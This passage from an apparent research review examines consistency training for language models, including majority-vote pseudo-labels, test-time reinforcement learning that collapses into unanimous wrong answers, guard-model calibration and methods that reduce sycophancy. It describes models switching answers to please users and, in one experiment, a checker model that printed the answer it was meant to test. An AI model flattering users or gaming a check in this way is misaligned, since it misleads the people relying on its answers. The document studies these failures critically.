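Hejabi and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen model's majority labels on validation questions. On WiC, 99.6% of the questions had a strict majority, but the F1 of the majority labels was only 1.20 out of 100. A score this low on a yes-or-no task probably means that the model gave almost every question the same label, which would make about half of its labels right if the two labels are equally common. If so, the model was already close to collapse before training, and the pseudo-labels reinforced it. Hejabi and colleagues report raw agreement, not Fleiss'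 kappa, so the problem shows up only in F1.

On the third round of ANLI, Qwen's agreement rose by almost 16 points, from 52.84% to 68.68%, but its F1 rose by less than five, from 31.02 to 35.77. Some of the new agreement must be on wrong answers. The model can't answer both wordings correctly more often than it answers correctly on average, so agreement minus accuracy is the smallest possible share of pairs in which it gives the same wrong answer to both. The table uses F1 in place of accuracy, so its last column is approximate.

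| Model and dataset | Pairwise agreement | F1 | Minimum agreement on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, StoryCloze | 80.7 → 96.1 | 65.0 → 94.2 | 16 → 2 |
| Llama, WinoGrande | 80.9 → 98.9 | 52.2 → 66.8 | 29 → 32 |
| Qwen, ANLI round 3 | 52.8 → 68.7 | 31.0 → 35.8 | 22 → 33 |
| Llama, ANLI round 1 | 48.1 → 73.5 | 32.3 → 36.4 | 16 → 37 |
| Llama, WSC | 52.3 → 88.8 | 44.7 → 54.6 | 8 → 34 |

F1 rose in every row. On StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, training removed most errors, leaving few for different wordings to agree on. On WSC, the minimum share of pairs rose from 8% to 34% even though F1 improved by ten points. Because these figures are lower limits, the true share may not have risen by the same amount.

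WinoGrande, another pronoun test, allows a more precise calculation because it has only two labels and five wordings. A question has a pairwise agreement of 60% if its answers split four to one, and 40% if they split three to two. Llama's average agreement was 80.9% before training, so between 32% and 48% of questions had some disagreement. Training raised the average to 98.9%, which means only 2–3% of questions still had any. With an F1 of 66.8, about a third of the answers were still wrong, so more than nine in ten of those errors were on questions that got the same answer in all five wordings. A user who reworded a question to check the answer would therefore catch almost none of the errors after training, though they would have caught some before.

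The rule for skipping questions gives the least protection on tasks with two labels, such as yes-or-no questions. WinoGrande has two labels and an odd number of wordings, so one label always gets more than half of the votes and training never skips a question. WiC has two labels and ten wordings, so training skips only exact ties. On HellaSwag, which has four labels and four wordings, training skipped about a third of the questions. Hejabi and colleagues also warn that the rule can bias training towards easier questions.

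Poor pseudo-labels don't always do harm. On HellaSwag, the majority labels had an F1 of only 37.83 on the validation questions, yet the trained Qwen model scored 70.28 on the test questions. The mistakes in the labels probably followed no pattern the model could learn, much like the random errors in Krestnikov's experiments. On WiC, by contrast, the pattern "always give this label" is very easy to learn.

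Hejabi and colleagues show that F2C makes some models' answers more consistent across wordings but not much more accurate. They state that they did not evaluate calibration. The hard target strongly suggests that the models also became more confident in their wrong answers, but early stopping limits how far training goes, and a small model may have been overconfident on these tasks from the start. Hejabi and colleagues already compute a log-likelihood for every label under every wording, so they could measure any change in confidence without running the model again.

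### Agreement across languages

A translation is also a wording, and Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, trained models to answer alike in different languages. Their target is neither an average nor a majority label. If $p_1(a)$ is the original model's probability for answer $a$ in one language and $p_2(a)$ is its probability for the translated answer in the other, the target in the first language is

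$$\pi^*(a) \propto p_1(a)\, p_2(a)^{\beta}$$

With $\beta$ equal to 1, the target is the product of the two languages' probabilities for each answer, rescaled to add up to one. The more certain language has more influence. For example, if there is only one wrong answer and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% in English and 40% in German, the correct answer's target probability is 86%, compared with 65% under a simple average.

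This works well if the model is usually more certain when it is right. Liu and colleagues checked this for Qwen2.5-14B on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many languages. The average entropy of the model's probabilities over the four options was 0.41 when it answered correctly and 0.98 when it answered incorrectly. They offer this difference as a reason for the gains in accuracy. However, the two figures describe the model's answers in general, and the paper doesn't report how training changed them.

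The same formula suggests the figures could change a great deal. A split of 65/20/10/5 has an entropy of 0.98, like a typical wrong answer. If the model gives this split in both languages, with 65% on the same wrong option, multiplying the two gives that option 89%, and entropy falls to 0.42, almost exactly the level of a typical right answer. The shared error would then look like a correct answer to anyone using entropy to find mistakes. So although the target can correct an error when the languages disagree, it makes the model more certain of a shared error than it was in either language.

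Liu and colleagues used the method to train five models on MMMLU in 12 languages at once. Accuracy rose for all five models, both in English and on average in the other languages. The gains in English ranged from 0.4 points to 7.5 points, with the largest for Llama 3.1 8B. Consistency, measured by comparing how a model ranks the answer options in each pair of languages, rose by 2.7 to 10.6 points.

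Liu and colleagues compared this with CALM, a method that takes the majority answer across languages and trains the model to prefer that answer wherever the model had answered differently. CALM also raised consistency for all five models, by 0.3 to 4.2 points, but it lowered English accuracy for four of them and left the fifth unchanged. Llama lost 2.2 points in English and 5.0 points in the other languages. Liu and colleagues blame votes from languages in which the models do little better than guessing. They name Swahili and Yoruba, which can't be the cause because this experiment excluded both. Another possible cause is that English, usually a model's strongest language, gets only one vote in twelve.

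A separate experiment with English and Swahili shows that little can be inferred about accuracy from a consistency score. Liu and colleagues varied $\beta$ so that one language moved more than the other. Before training, the consistency score was 49.37.

| Setting | Consistency after training | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili mostly fixed | 59.50 | −11.74 | +0.18 |
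| Equal weights | 59.21 | −4.80 | +2.29 |
| English mostly fixed | 56.59 | about the same | +4.24 |

Accuracy suffered most in the setting with the highest consistency and was best in the one with the lowest, so a developer who chose between these models by consistency alone would pick the worst. Choosing well required knowing which language the model was more accurate in, which came from checking its answers against correct ones.

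### Fine-tuning with correct answers

Using correct answers as the training target, instead of the model's own vote, should prevent training from reinforcing errors. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three small models to restate each multiple-choice question, paraphrase it and check that the answer stays the same before giving it. Choi measured consistency by asking each question in three wordings and computing the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across them. The reported score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation, so a higher score means more consistent accuracy.

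Llama 3.1 8B's consistency score on mathematical questions rose from 1.924 to 2.316, meaning the average standard deviation fell from about 26 percentage points to 20. But its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%. Accuracy rose in the other five combinations of model and subject, including Llama on general knowledge, where it went from 78.1% to 79.8%. In another of the five, Mistral 7B on mathematics, accuracy rose by six points while consistency fell slightly.

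The loss on mathematics shows that correct answers in training don't guarantee that accuracy holds. It also shows a limit of the consistency score, which improves when a model goes from sometimes right to always wrong on a question. Being wrong in every wording gives a standard deviation of zero, the best possible value. The result is hard to interpret further because Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B was perfectly reliable in one or two of the three wordings but not in all three. Almost any change to that model would make it look more consistent on these questions, so part of its improvement may come from how they were selected.

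In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two Llama models on answers from GPT-4, a larger, stronger model. GPT-4 wrote four paraphrases of each question, answered them and shortened the answers to a word or two. It then chose the best answer to each paraphrase from a list that included the known correct one. Most of the paper's consistency measures compare the text or meaning of the answers, so a model could score higher by adopting a more uniform style.

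The Chain of Guidance researchers had people mark Llama 2 7B's answers to held-out TruthfulQA questions as right or wrong. After LoRA training on the Chain of Guidance data, accuracy rose from 49.9% to 53.1%, and the share of answer pairs in which both were right rose from 32.6% to 34.7%. The researchers take this as evidence that the model became more consistent by being right more often.

In the reported results, 53.1% of answers are right and both answers are right in 34.7% of pairs, so exactly one is right in 36.8% of pairs and neither is right in 28.5%.

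| Pairs of answers to one question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 32.6% | 34.7% |
| One right, one wrong | 34.6% | 36.8% |
| Both wrong | 32.8% | 28.5% |

Pairs with two wrong answers became rarer, so there is no sign that training made errors more stable. But pairs with one right and one wrong answer became slightly more common, so the trained model was no more consistent in whether it got a question right. Some of the increase in measured consistency may therefore be stylistic. The test set had only about 80 questions, so shifts of two to four points are weak evidence either way. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning without Chain of Guidance had already brought accuracy to 52.3%.

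Raj and colleagues ran general benchmarks before and after training, and scores dropped significantly only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The drop was larger when they updated all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA. Together with Choi's result, this suggests that mathematics is a good place to look for side effects, even when the training questions are about something else.

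### Guard models that became better calibrated

The improved calibration of guard models in *Guarding the Meaning* is the best counterexample to the worry about overconfidence. The paper reports that expected calibration error (ECE) fell by up to 40%, but the largest drop in its tables is about 35%, from 0.283 to 0.185, for the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA Guard. ECE fell by 28% for the 8-billion-parameter version and by 8% and 12% for the two ShieldGemma models, but it rose for the two Granite Guardian models.

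A further test in the paper uses temperature scaling to show the direction of the change. This method corrects a classifier's confidence by dividing its log-odds by a number $T$, chosen to fit labelled data. A $T$ above 1 means the classifier was overconfident, and a $T$ below 1 means it was underconfident.

| Guard model | Best $T$ before training | Best $T$ after training |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 5.00 | 2.82 |
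| LLaMA Guard 8B | 5.00 | 3.22 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| ShieldGemma, both sizes | 5.00 | 5.00 |

After training, every model needed a lower $T$ except ShieldGemma, which stayed at the highest value the test allowed. Training had made the other models less confident relative to their accuracy. This helped LLaMA Guard, which had been overconfident, but apparently left Granite Guardian underconfident. So the rise in Granite Guardian's calibration error is probably not the harm that the overconfidence rate is meant to detect.

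The training differed from F2C in several ways, of which the most important is probably the target. Training moved the safety scores for all paraphrases of a response towards one percentile of the set, and nothing pushed them further towards 0 or 1. Using a percentile also mattered, since the plain mean had brought no average gain in calibration.

It also helped that LLaMA Guard started out so overconfident that almost any pull towards the middle would improve its calibration. In addition, the percentile rule usually leans towards "unsafe", because its designers judged that missing a harmful response is worse than flagging a harmless one. A developer who trains a model on factual questions has no equivalent outside knowledge about which errors to avoid. For example, a set of conflicting answers about Australia's capital doesn't indicate which way to lean.

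The quality of the paraphrases is a weak point. A small language model both wrote them and judged whether they kept the meaning. By human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted at its default setting were close in meaning, although stricter settings did better. In one training-style pair, the paper treats "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent, though a guard model might reasonably score them differently. Training a model to give the same score to sentences that mean different things teaches it to ignore a real distinction, whatever the target score is.

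The paper measures calibration error, not confident mistakes, so it doesn't give an overconfidence rate. After training, the ShieldGemma models still had calibration errors above 0.42 and were right about 49% of the time, so many of their mistakes must have been confident.

### Direct measurements of confidence

Two studies of ordinary fine-tuning measured confidence more directly, though neither trained for agreement across wordings. In one, *Confident in a Confidence Score*, token probability tended to rise even where output quality fell.

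The other, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), used the model's stated confidence on TruthfulQA to calculate the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A lower score is better. Fine-tuning generally raised the score, in one case by 14.7 points with the standard method and by 9.1 points with the paper's own method, which adjusts the learning rate according to the loss.

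Fine-tuning can damage calibration even without a consistency target, so a rise in confident errors after F2C or CALM would not by itself show that the target caused it.

None of the experiments that trained for agreement included a count of confident wrong answers before and after training. The table shows changes in agreement, consistency score and accuracy in percentage points, except where it gives the values before and after training.

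| Method and model | Training target | Correct answers used | Change in consistency | Change in accuracy | Confidence on errors measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm distillation, T0-3B | Sampled answer from another wording | No | Kappa 0.384 → 0.440 | Up on 9 of 11 datasets, −10.9 on WSC | No |
| Swarm distillation, Qwen2.5-3B | Sampled answer from another wording | Not in training | Agreement −0.38 | F1 +1.40 | No |
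| F2C, Qwen2.5-3B | Strict-majority label | Only to choose the saved copy and settings | Agreement +11.62 | F1 +8.94 | No |
| F2C, Llama-3.2-3B | Strict-majority label | Only to choose the saved copy and settings | Agreement +14.21 | F1 +7.98 | No |
| CALM, Llama 3.1 8B | Majority answer across languages | No | Score +3.0 | English −2.2, others −5.0 | No |
| Crosslingual training, Llama 3.1 8B | Product of the probabilities in two languages | No | Score +9.4 | English +7.5, others +7.6 | No; entropy on errors for another model, with no before-and-after comparison |
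| RoParQ fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | Correct answer with a paraphrase check | Yes | Score 1.924 → 2.316 | −5.3 | No |
| Chain of Guidance with LoRA, Llama 2 7B | GPT-4's choice from a list with the correct answer | Yes | Both answers right in 32.6% → 34.7% of pairs | +3.2 | No |
| Guard-model training, LLaMA Guard 8B | Percentile of safety scores | No | Average rate of label flips 44.5% → 24.7% | +2.1 | Only overall calibration: ECE 0.256 → 0.183 |

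## What happens when a model is rewarded for matching its own majority answer

F2C and CALM use a majority answer as a training label. Reinforcement learning can use it as a reward instead, and several studies have tracked individual questions during this kind of training. In some runs, the model's answers to a question end up nearly all the same and always wrong, while other runs improve accuracy almost as much as training on correct answers does.

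### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without the correct answers. Each round has four steps:

1. The model answers a question many times with random sampling. The standard set-up draws 64 answers.
2. The most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label, even if it makes up less than half of the answers.
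3. Answers that match the pseudo-label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.
4. An update makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable. The next round samples from the updated model.

TTRL roughly tripled the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the 2024 AIME competition. Zuo and colleagues also report that trained models score above the starting model's majority vote and come close to models trained on the same questions with correct answers.

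*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 18 of 32 answers share one mistake, 10 are correct and 4 are other mistakes. The usual algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the question's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. The 18 matching answers then get a weight of +0.88 and the other 14 get −1.13, so training suppresses each correct answer as strongly as each of the other mistakes. If all 32 answers match, every weight is zero, so a question on which the model is unanimously wrong gives no reward signal that could correct it.

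TTRL enforces agreement between samples from a single wording of a prompt, not between different wordings. It is still relevant to consistency training because its pseudo-label is the same kind of hard target that F2C uses, and Africa and Mani's formula applies to both. TTRL also repeats the vote every round, which allows the feedback loop between votes and rewards.

### Gains and collapses

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested TTRL on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and six benchmarks. They measured accuracy at the end of each run, not at its best point, so late failures count. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and in the other three the run collapsed before the end. Some of the largest changes were:

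| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after TTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2025 | 6.1% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 8.0% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AIME 2025 | 0.8% | Collapsed |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 40.3% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU-Pro mathematics | 43.5% | Collapsed |

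Co-Reward, a related method that rewards agreement across different versions of a question, lost accuracy or collapsed in all seven combinations where TTRL did, and in one more. Rewarding agreement across wordings was therefore no safer than rewarding the majority answer, at least for these models.

Wang and colleagues describe the collapse of Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025. The majority answers were almost all wrong from the start, but the share of samples that gave the majority answer rose throughout training and approached 100%. Accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero, a trivial loss of about eight right answers in 960, but the model's wrong answers went from scattered to nearly unanimous. If confidence is measured by agreement between samples, both the overconfidence rate and the confident-error rate ended near 100%. The reward directly raises this agreement, and nothing in the method stopped the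 rise when the labels were wrong.

A larger vote would not have helped. A vote can go wrong because the model's most probable answer is wrong, or because the sample happens to favour a less probable answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one with probability $\rho$. Wang and colleagues show that the chance of $m$ samples favouring the less probable answer is at most

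$$e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.4, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer. The vote is wrong at least 72% of the time with 64 samples and at least 99% of the time with 256.

Some methods try to fix this by accounting for how strong the majority is. Wang and colleagues' method makes smaller updates when the majority is weak, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes rewarding an answer only when the consensus is strong. On MMLU-Pro mathematics, Wang and colleagues' method brought Qwen2.5-1.5B to 45.3%, compared with 10.9% for TTRL. But it collapsed on AIME 2025, as TTRL did, and they point out that no method can distinguish a strong wrong majority from a correct one without outside information.

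### The correct-answer extinction window

Liao and colleagues checked majority answers against the answer key and found that they were wrong more often on harder benchmarks. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) compared the share of right answers to each problem in the first three checkpoints with the share in the last five. They counted a problem as degraded if this share started at 50% or more and fell by more than 20 percentage points, and as learned if it rose from below 15% to at least 50%.

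| Model on MATH-500 | Accuracy before and after TTRL | Degraded problems | Learned problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 43.9% → 52.1% | 53.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% → 81.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9% → 89.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that rising accuracy hides widespread damage, but the table overstates the damage in two ways. The definitions make it easier for a problem to count as degraded than as learned. A problem that goes from 30% to 100% correct also counts as stable, which is how Qwen3-4B could gain 36 points while learning almost nothing by this measure.

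The Llama figures also can't all describe the same final model. Its degraded problems lost 63 points on average, and another 36.4% of problems stayed below 50% throughout. Even on the most generous assumptions, final accuracy would be under 45%, but the reported figure is 52.1%. That figure probably comes from an earlier checkpoint. If so, a developer who checked accuracy at the end would have noticed the damage.

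Lin and colleagues looked at problems where the model's answers got worse during training or were wrong throughout. For Llama on MATH-500, the correct answer to these problems at first won the vote in about 58% of training steps, but by the last third of training it almost never won. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the correct-answer extinction window. It covers roughly the first third of training on MATH-500 and ends sooner on the harder AIME problems.

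The flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. A fall in this rate can warn of declining accuracy, and measuring it doesn't require correct answers. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1% of samples were correct while the flip rate was high, but only 3.3% were correct after it collapsed. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on right answers, so a drop may be the consistency a developer wants. Lin and colleagues used the flip rate to decide when to reduce rewards, protect minority answers or skip updates. This cut the share of Llama's MATH-500 problems that lost any accuracy from 60.2% to 28.0%.

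Counting degraded problems misses some new confident errors. A problem that the model never answers correctly can't count as degraded, but the model's wrong answers to it can still become unanimous, as Qwen2.5-1.5B's did on AIME 2025.

Shen and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B are the clearest example of accuracy rising while uncertainty disappears. On 40 problems from the AMC, an easier competition, TTRL raised accuracy from 12.4% to 49.5%. But in 32 attempts per problem, the trained model gave at least one right answer on only 20 of the problems, which means it was right almost every time on those and never on the rest. When Shen and colleagues instead trained the same starting model with correct answers, it gave at least one right answer on 95% of the problems.

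### Lucky hits

A wrong pseudo-label can still produce many correct rewards, because wrong answers that differ from it earn zero, as they should. TTRL calls this a "lucky hit". If the pseudo-label is a wrong answer that appears 6 times in 32, the correct answer appears twice, and the other 24 are different mistakes, then 24 of the 32 rewards are right, or 75%. In Shen and colleagues' example, 18 of the 32 answers make the same mistake, and only 4 rewards are right.

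When the label is wrong, the share of correct rewards is

$$1 - (\text{share of the majority answer}) - (\text{share of the correct answer})$$

Lucky hits therefore depend on the model's wrong answers being varied, and TTRL makes them less varied. As agreement on a wrong answer approaches 100%, the share of correct rewards on that question approaches zero.

Shen and colleagues checked the rewards against the answer key. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, about 94% of rewards were correct at the end of training, counting questions with right and wrong labels together. But 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers, so reward accuracy can be high even when most of the errors are of the most harmful kind. For Llama-3.1-8B on the AMC problems, only 61% of rewards were correct over the whole run, and 48% of the rewarded answers were wrong.

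When the majority answer is wrong, a lucky hit doesn't help the model on that question, so any benefit has to come from its effect on other questions. Making the other wrong answers less probable leaves more probability for the majority answer, which is the only one rewarded.

### Why errors on different questions can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer the strongest defence of majority rewards. They argue that most explanations treat each question separately, while training adds up the gradients of many questions, each the parameter change computed from that question's rewards, and applies the sum to shared parameters. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. A wrong label therefore has little direct effect on its own question, and matters mainly if many wrong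 labels change the parameters in the same direction.

Let $v_1, \dots, v_B$ be the pushes from $B$ questions, $s$ their typical length, and $\bar\rho$ their average alignment, which is 0 if they point in unrelated directions and 1 if they are all the same. The squared length of their sum is

$$\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\Big\|^2 = B s^2\big(1 + (B-1)\bar\rho\big)$$

For Qwen3-4B, Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of 0.022 for rewards based on correct answers, on questions where the majority was right. The errors that majority voting adds had an alignment of at most 0.0004, about the same as for random rewards. This difference matters more in larger batches, because aligned pushes add up while unrelated ones largely cancel. If the individual pushes are equally long, the sum of the correct ones is only 1.07 times as long as the sum of the errors in a batch of 8, but about 2.5 times as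 long in a batch of 256.

Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models by splitting the questions into two halves. They computed the update from majority rewards on one half and compared its direction with that of the update from correct answers on the other half. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, ranged from 0.36 to 0.83 across the models. Two updates that both used correct answers were hardly more alike, at 0.37 to 0.84, because each half contains different questions. After correcting for this noise, they estimated a similarity of about 1 for every model. On average, then, majority rewards pushed the parameters in the same direction as correct answers would have.

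Another test changed the pattern of errors while keeping their number the same. Reversing 20% of the correct rewards at random for Qwen3-1.7B left the estimated similarity at about 1, but reversing the same share by a rule based on response length lowered it to 0.29. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that models learn false rules much more readily than random errors.

The effect also reached questions outside the training set. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-4B's majority answer was wrong on 66 before training. After 20 steps of training with majority rewards, it was right on 13 of them (19.7%), compared with 7.3% from drawing new samples alone. Of the 68 majority answers that were right before training, only three became wrong. A model's own votes on a question can't correct its majority answer, so these gains must come from training on other questions. This may also be how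 Zuo and colleagues' models exceeded the accuracy of their starting majority vote.

Wilson and colleagues limit their claim to individual updates. In their full training runs on Qwen3-4B, rewarding correct answers still gave better results than rewarding majority answers. Single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 23.7 points with majority rewards and 26.2 with correct-answer rewards, but the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote rose by only 2.6 points with majority rewards and 9.9 with correct-answer rewards. So majority rewards mainly taught the model to give in one attempt the answer it would have chosen by vote. They trained only one model, for 26 steps. Over the nine steps they examined, the errors built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

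The main comparison also leaves out the questions that matter most for confident errors, those with no right samples. It includes only questions with both right and wrong samples, because correct-answer rewards give no signal when every sample is wrong. Majority voting can still reward a wrong answer on those questions. When Wilson and colleagues added the missing questions for Qwen3-4B, the estimated similarity hardly changed, but the part of the update that pointed in other directions grew from 43% to 75% of the length of the correct update.

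Even in these favourable conditions, the model repeated its wrong majority answers more often after training with majority rewards. At the start, the share of samples that matched the majority was 9 points higher than the share that were correct. This gap grew to 15 points with majority rewards, so at least 15% of the samples repeated a wrong majority answer. It stayed at 9 to 10 points with correct-answer rewards. A majority reward can therefore improve accuracy much as a correct-answer reward does, while also making errors more consistent.

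### When the reward helps and when it harms

The studies that found damage trained in very different conditions from Wilson and colleagues:

| Training run | Questions available | Questions per batch | Passes through the questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B on AIME 2025 | 30 | 24 | 240 | Nearly unanimous, no right answers |
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500 | 500 | 8 | 30 | 53.8% of problems degraded |
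| Wilson and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 29,000 | 256 | Less than one | Accuracy up, more samples on wrong majorities |

Batch size probably explains part of the difference. For Llama-3.2-3B, the model that did worst in Lin and colleagues' study, Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own gradient caused about 30% of the change in its answers in a batch of 8, but only 0.8% in a batch of 64. In small batches, a wrong label can directly reinforce itself. But Qwen3-4B had almost no degraded problems at the same small batch size, so small batches alone aren't enough to cause a collapse.

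Training length matters because unrelated errors cancel across different questions but not when the same question is repeated. A model that sees 30 problems 240 times can receive the same wrong label repeatedly. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail in this case, but their run was too short to test it.

Initial accuracy also matters. The main difference between Wang and colleagues' two 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models is that one was specially trained in mathematics. The mathematics model started with higher accuracy on all six benchmarks and improved on all of them, while the general model collapsed on one and lost accuracy on two. But average accuracy alone is a poor predictor of improvement. The general model improved on AMC problems after starting at 22.0%, while Qwen2.5-3B fell from 53.6% to 46.0% on MMLU-Pro mathematics.

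The distribution of wrong answers, within and across questions, may be a better predictor. If the wrong answers to a question are scattered, the correct answer can win the vote with a small share. Multiple-choice questions leave less room for scatter, and TTRL improved accuracy in only 5 of Wang and colleagues' 10 multiple-choice combinations, compared with 18 of the other 20. If wrong answers follow a common pattern across questions, a larger batch won't cancel them out. Wilson and colleagues single out such shared misconceptions as dangerous.

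No study varied all of these conditions separately, so their relative importance is uncertain. The safest set-up would use large batches of varied questions, few repeats, and a model that already answers most of the questions correctly. Even this would probably protect average accuracy more than it would limit confident errors.

### Checking the votes with a tool

A vote can also use evidence from outside the model. Liao and colleagues' method changes only the vote in TTRL. A second language model turns each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that answer gets extra votes, five instead of one in the best-performing version.

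In the example with 18 matching mistakes and 10 correct answers, suppose that 6 of the correct answers pass the check and none of the mistakes do. The correct answer then gets 4 + 6 × 5 = 34 votes and beats the wrong answer, which gets 18. But if 5 of the mistakes also pass, the wrong answer gets 13 + 5 × 5 = 38 votes and still wins. The method therefore needs a checker that rarely approves mistakes.

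Liao and colleagues compared this method with TTRL on five models and three mathematics benchmarks, and it scored higher in all 15 cases. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024 but only from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single gain. Checking answers without running the code gave 18.3% on AIME 2024, so the check itself and running the code both contributed.

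The gain was much larger on logic puzzles in which each of two characters either always lies or always tells the truth. TTRL lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while votes checked with a logic solver raised it to 78.5%. Each puzzle has only four possible answers, so wrong answers can't be spread across many options, and a solver can check a proposed answer exactly.

A weak checker can lower accuracy. A model with 0.5 billion parameters averaged 14.3% with a checker of the same size, compared with 15.7% under ordinary TTRL. The checker often wrote a program that simply printed the answer it was supposed to test. Liao and colleagues also found that discarding every answer that failed the check worked less well than giving extra votes to answers that passed.

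Tool verification replaces only some of the false majorities. It changed the majority answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 questions but only 5.4% of AIME 2024 questions, although false majorities are more common on AIME. Wrong answers that still win the vote receive the same reward as before, and Liao and colleagues did not measure how confident the model became in them.

Many factual questions have no program that can check the answer, but a small set of questions with known answers can help to train a checker. Shen and colleagues trained one on 100 labelled mathematics questions and used it to correct the votes while Llama-3.1-8B trained on the AMC problems. The share of correct rewards rose from 61% to 89%, and the share of problems with at least one right answer in 32 attempts rose from 50% to 75%.

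## Training a model to ignore a user's mistaken suggestion

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whether or not the user suggests one. They do this to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt a user's view even when that view is wrong. For example, a model that answers "Canberra" to a plain question about Australia's capital may switch to "Sydney" if the user adds "I think it's Sydney".

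This form of consistency training pairs a question with the same question plus a user's suggestion. The model is trained to give its neutral answer, the one it gives without a suggestion, to both. It learns to resist mistaken suggestions, but it also learns to keep a wrong answer when the user suggests the right one.

### Bias-augmented consistency training

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the method, known as BCT, and tested it on GPT-3.5-turbo. It has three steps:

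1. The model answers a multiple-choice question that contains no suggestion, and the researchers record its answer and any reasoning.
2. They add a suggestion to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. They pick the suggested option at random.
3. They fine-tune the model to give the recorded response to the question with the suggestion.

None of these steps uses correct answers. To measure the effect, Chua and colleagues calculated how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested it, minus how often it chose that option without the suggestion. Training reduced this difference from 23% to 3%. In a control run, they trained the model on its own answers to neutral questions, and the difference fell only to 16%. Most of the improvement therefore came from pairing those answers with questions that contained a suggestion.

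The training also reduced some other influences on the model's answers. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the original model changed a right answer 50% of the time and the trained model did so 17% of the time. Training helped much less when the prompt contained a whole argument for a wrong option, where the difference fell from 67% to 59%.

These tests can't show whether the model now keeps its answer when it should change it. Their suggestions always point to a wrong option, and the "Are you sure?" test includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

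### Activation consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared BCT with a new method, activation consistency training (ACT), which matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\|h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(p_{\text{clean}})\big\|^2\Big]$$

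Here $p_{\text{clean}}$ is the neutral prompt and $p_{\text{wrapped}}$ is the same prompt with a suggestion. The activations $h$ come from layer $l$ at token $t$, and $\theta_0$ is the model's original parameters, which stay fixed as the reference. The average covers only the final tokens that the two prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable.

Irpan and colleagues first tried copying the neutral activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it read a prompt with a suggestion. This raised the share of cases in which the model avoided the suggested wrong answer from 49% to 86%. ACT trains the model to produce such activations itself.

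They tested both methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each cell below gives the share of answers that avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by accuracy on the unmodified questions.

| Model | Before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% / 61.0% | 61.7% / 61.6% | 64.0% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% / 76.9% | 80.0% / 78.7% | 82.4% / 77.7% |
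| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% / 65.9% | 74.0% / 66.0% | 73.3% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% / 81.4% | 79.5% / 82.3% | 80.1% / 83.3% |
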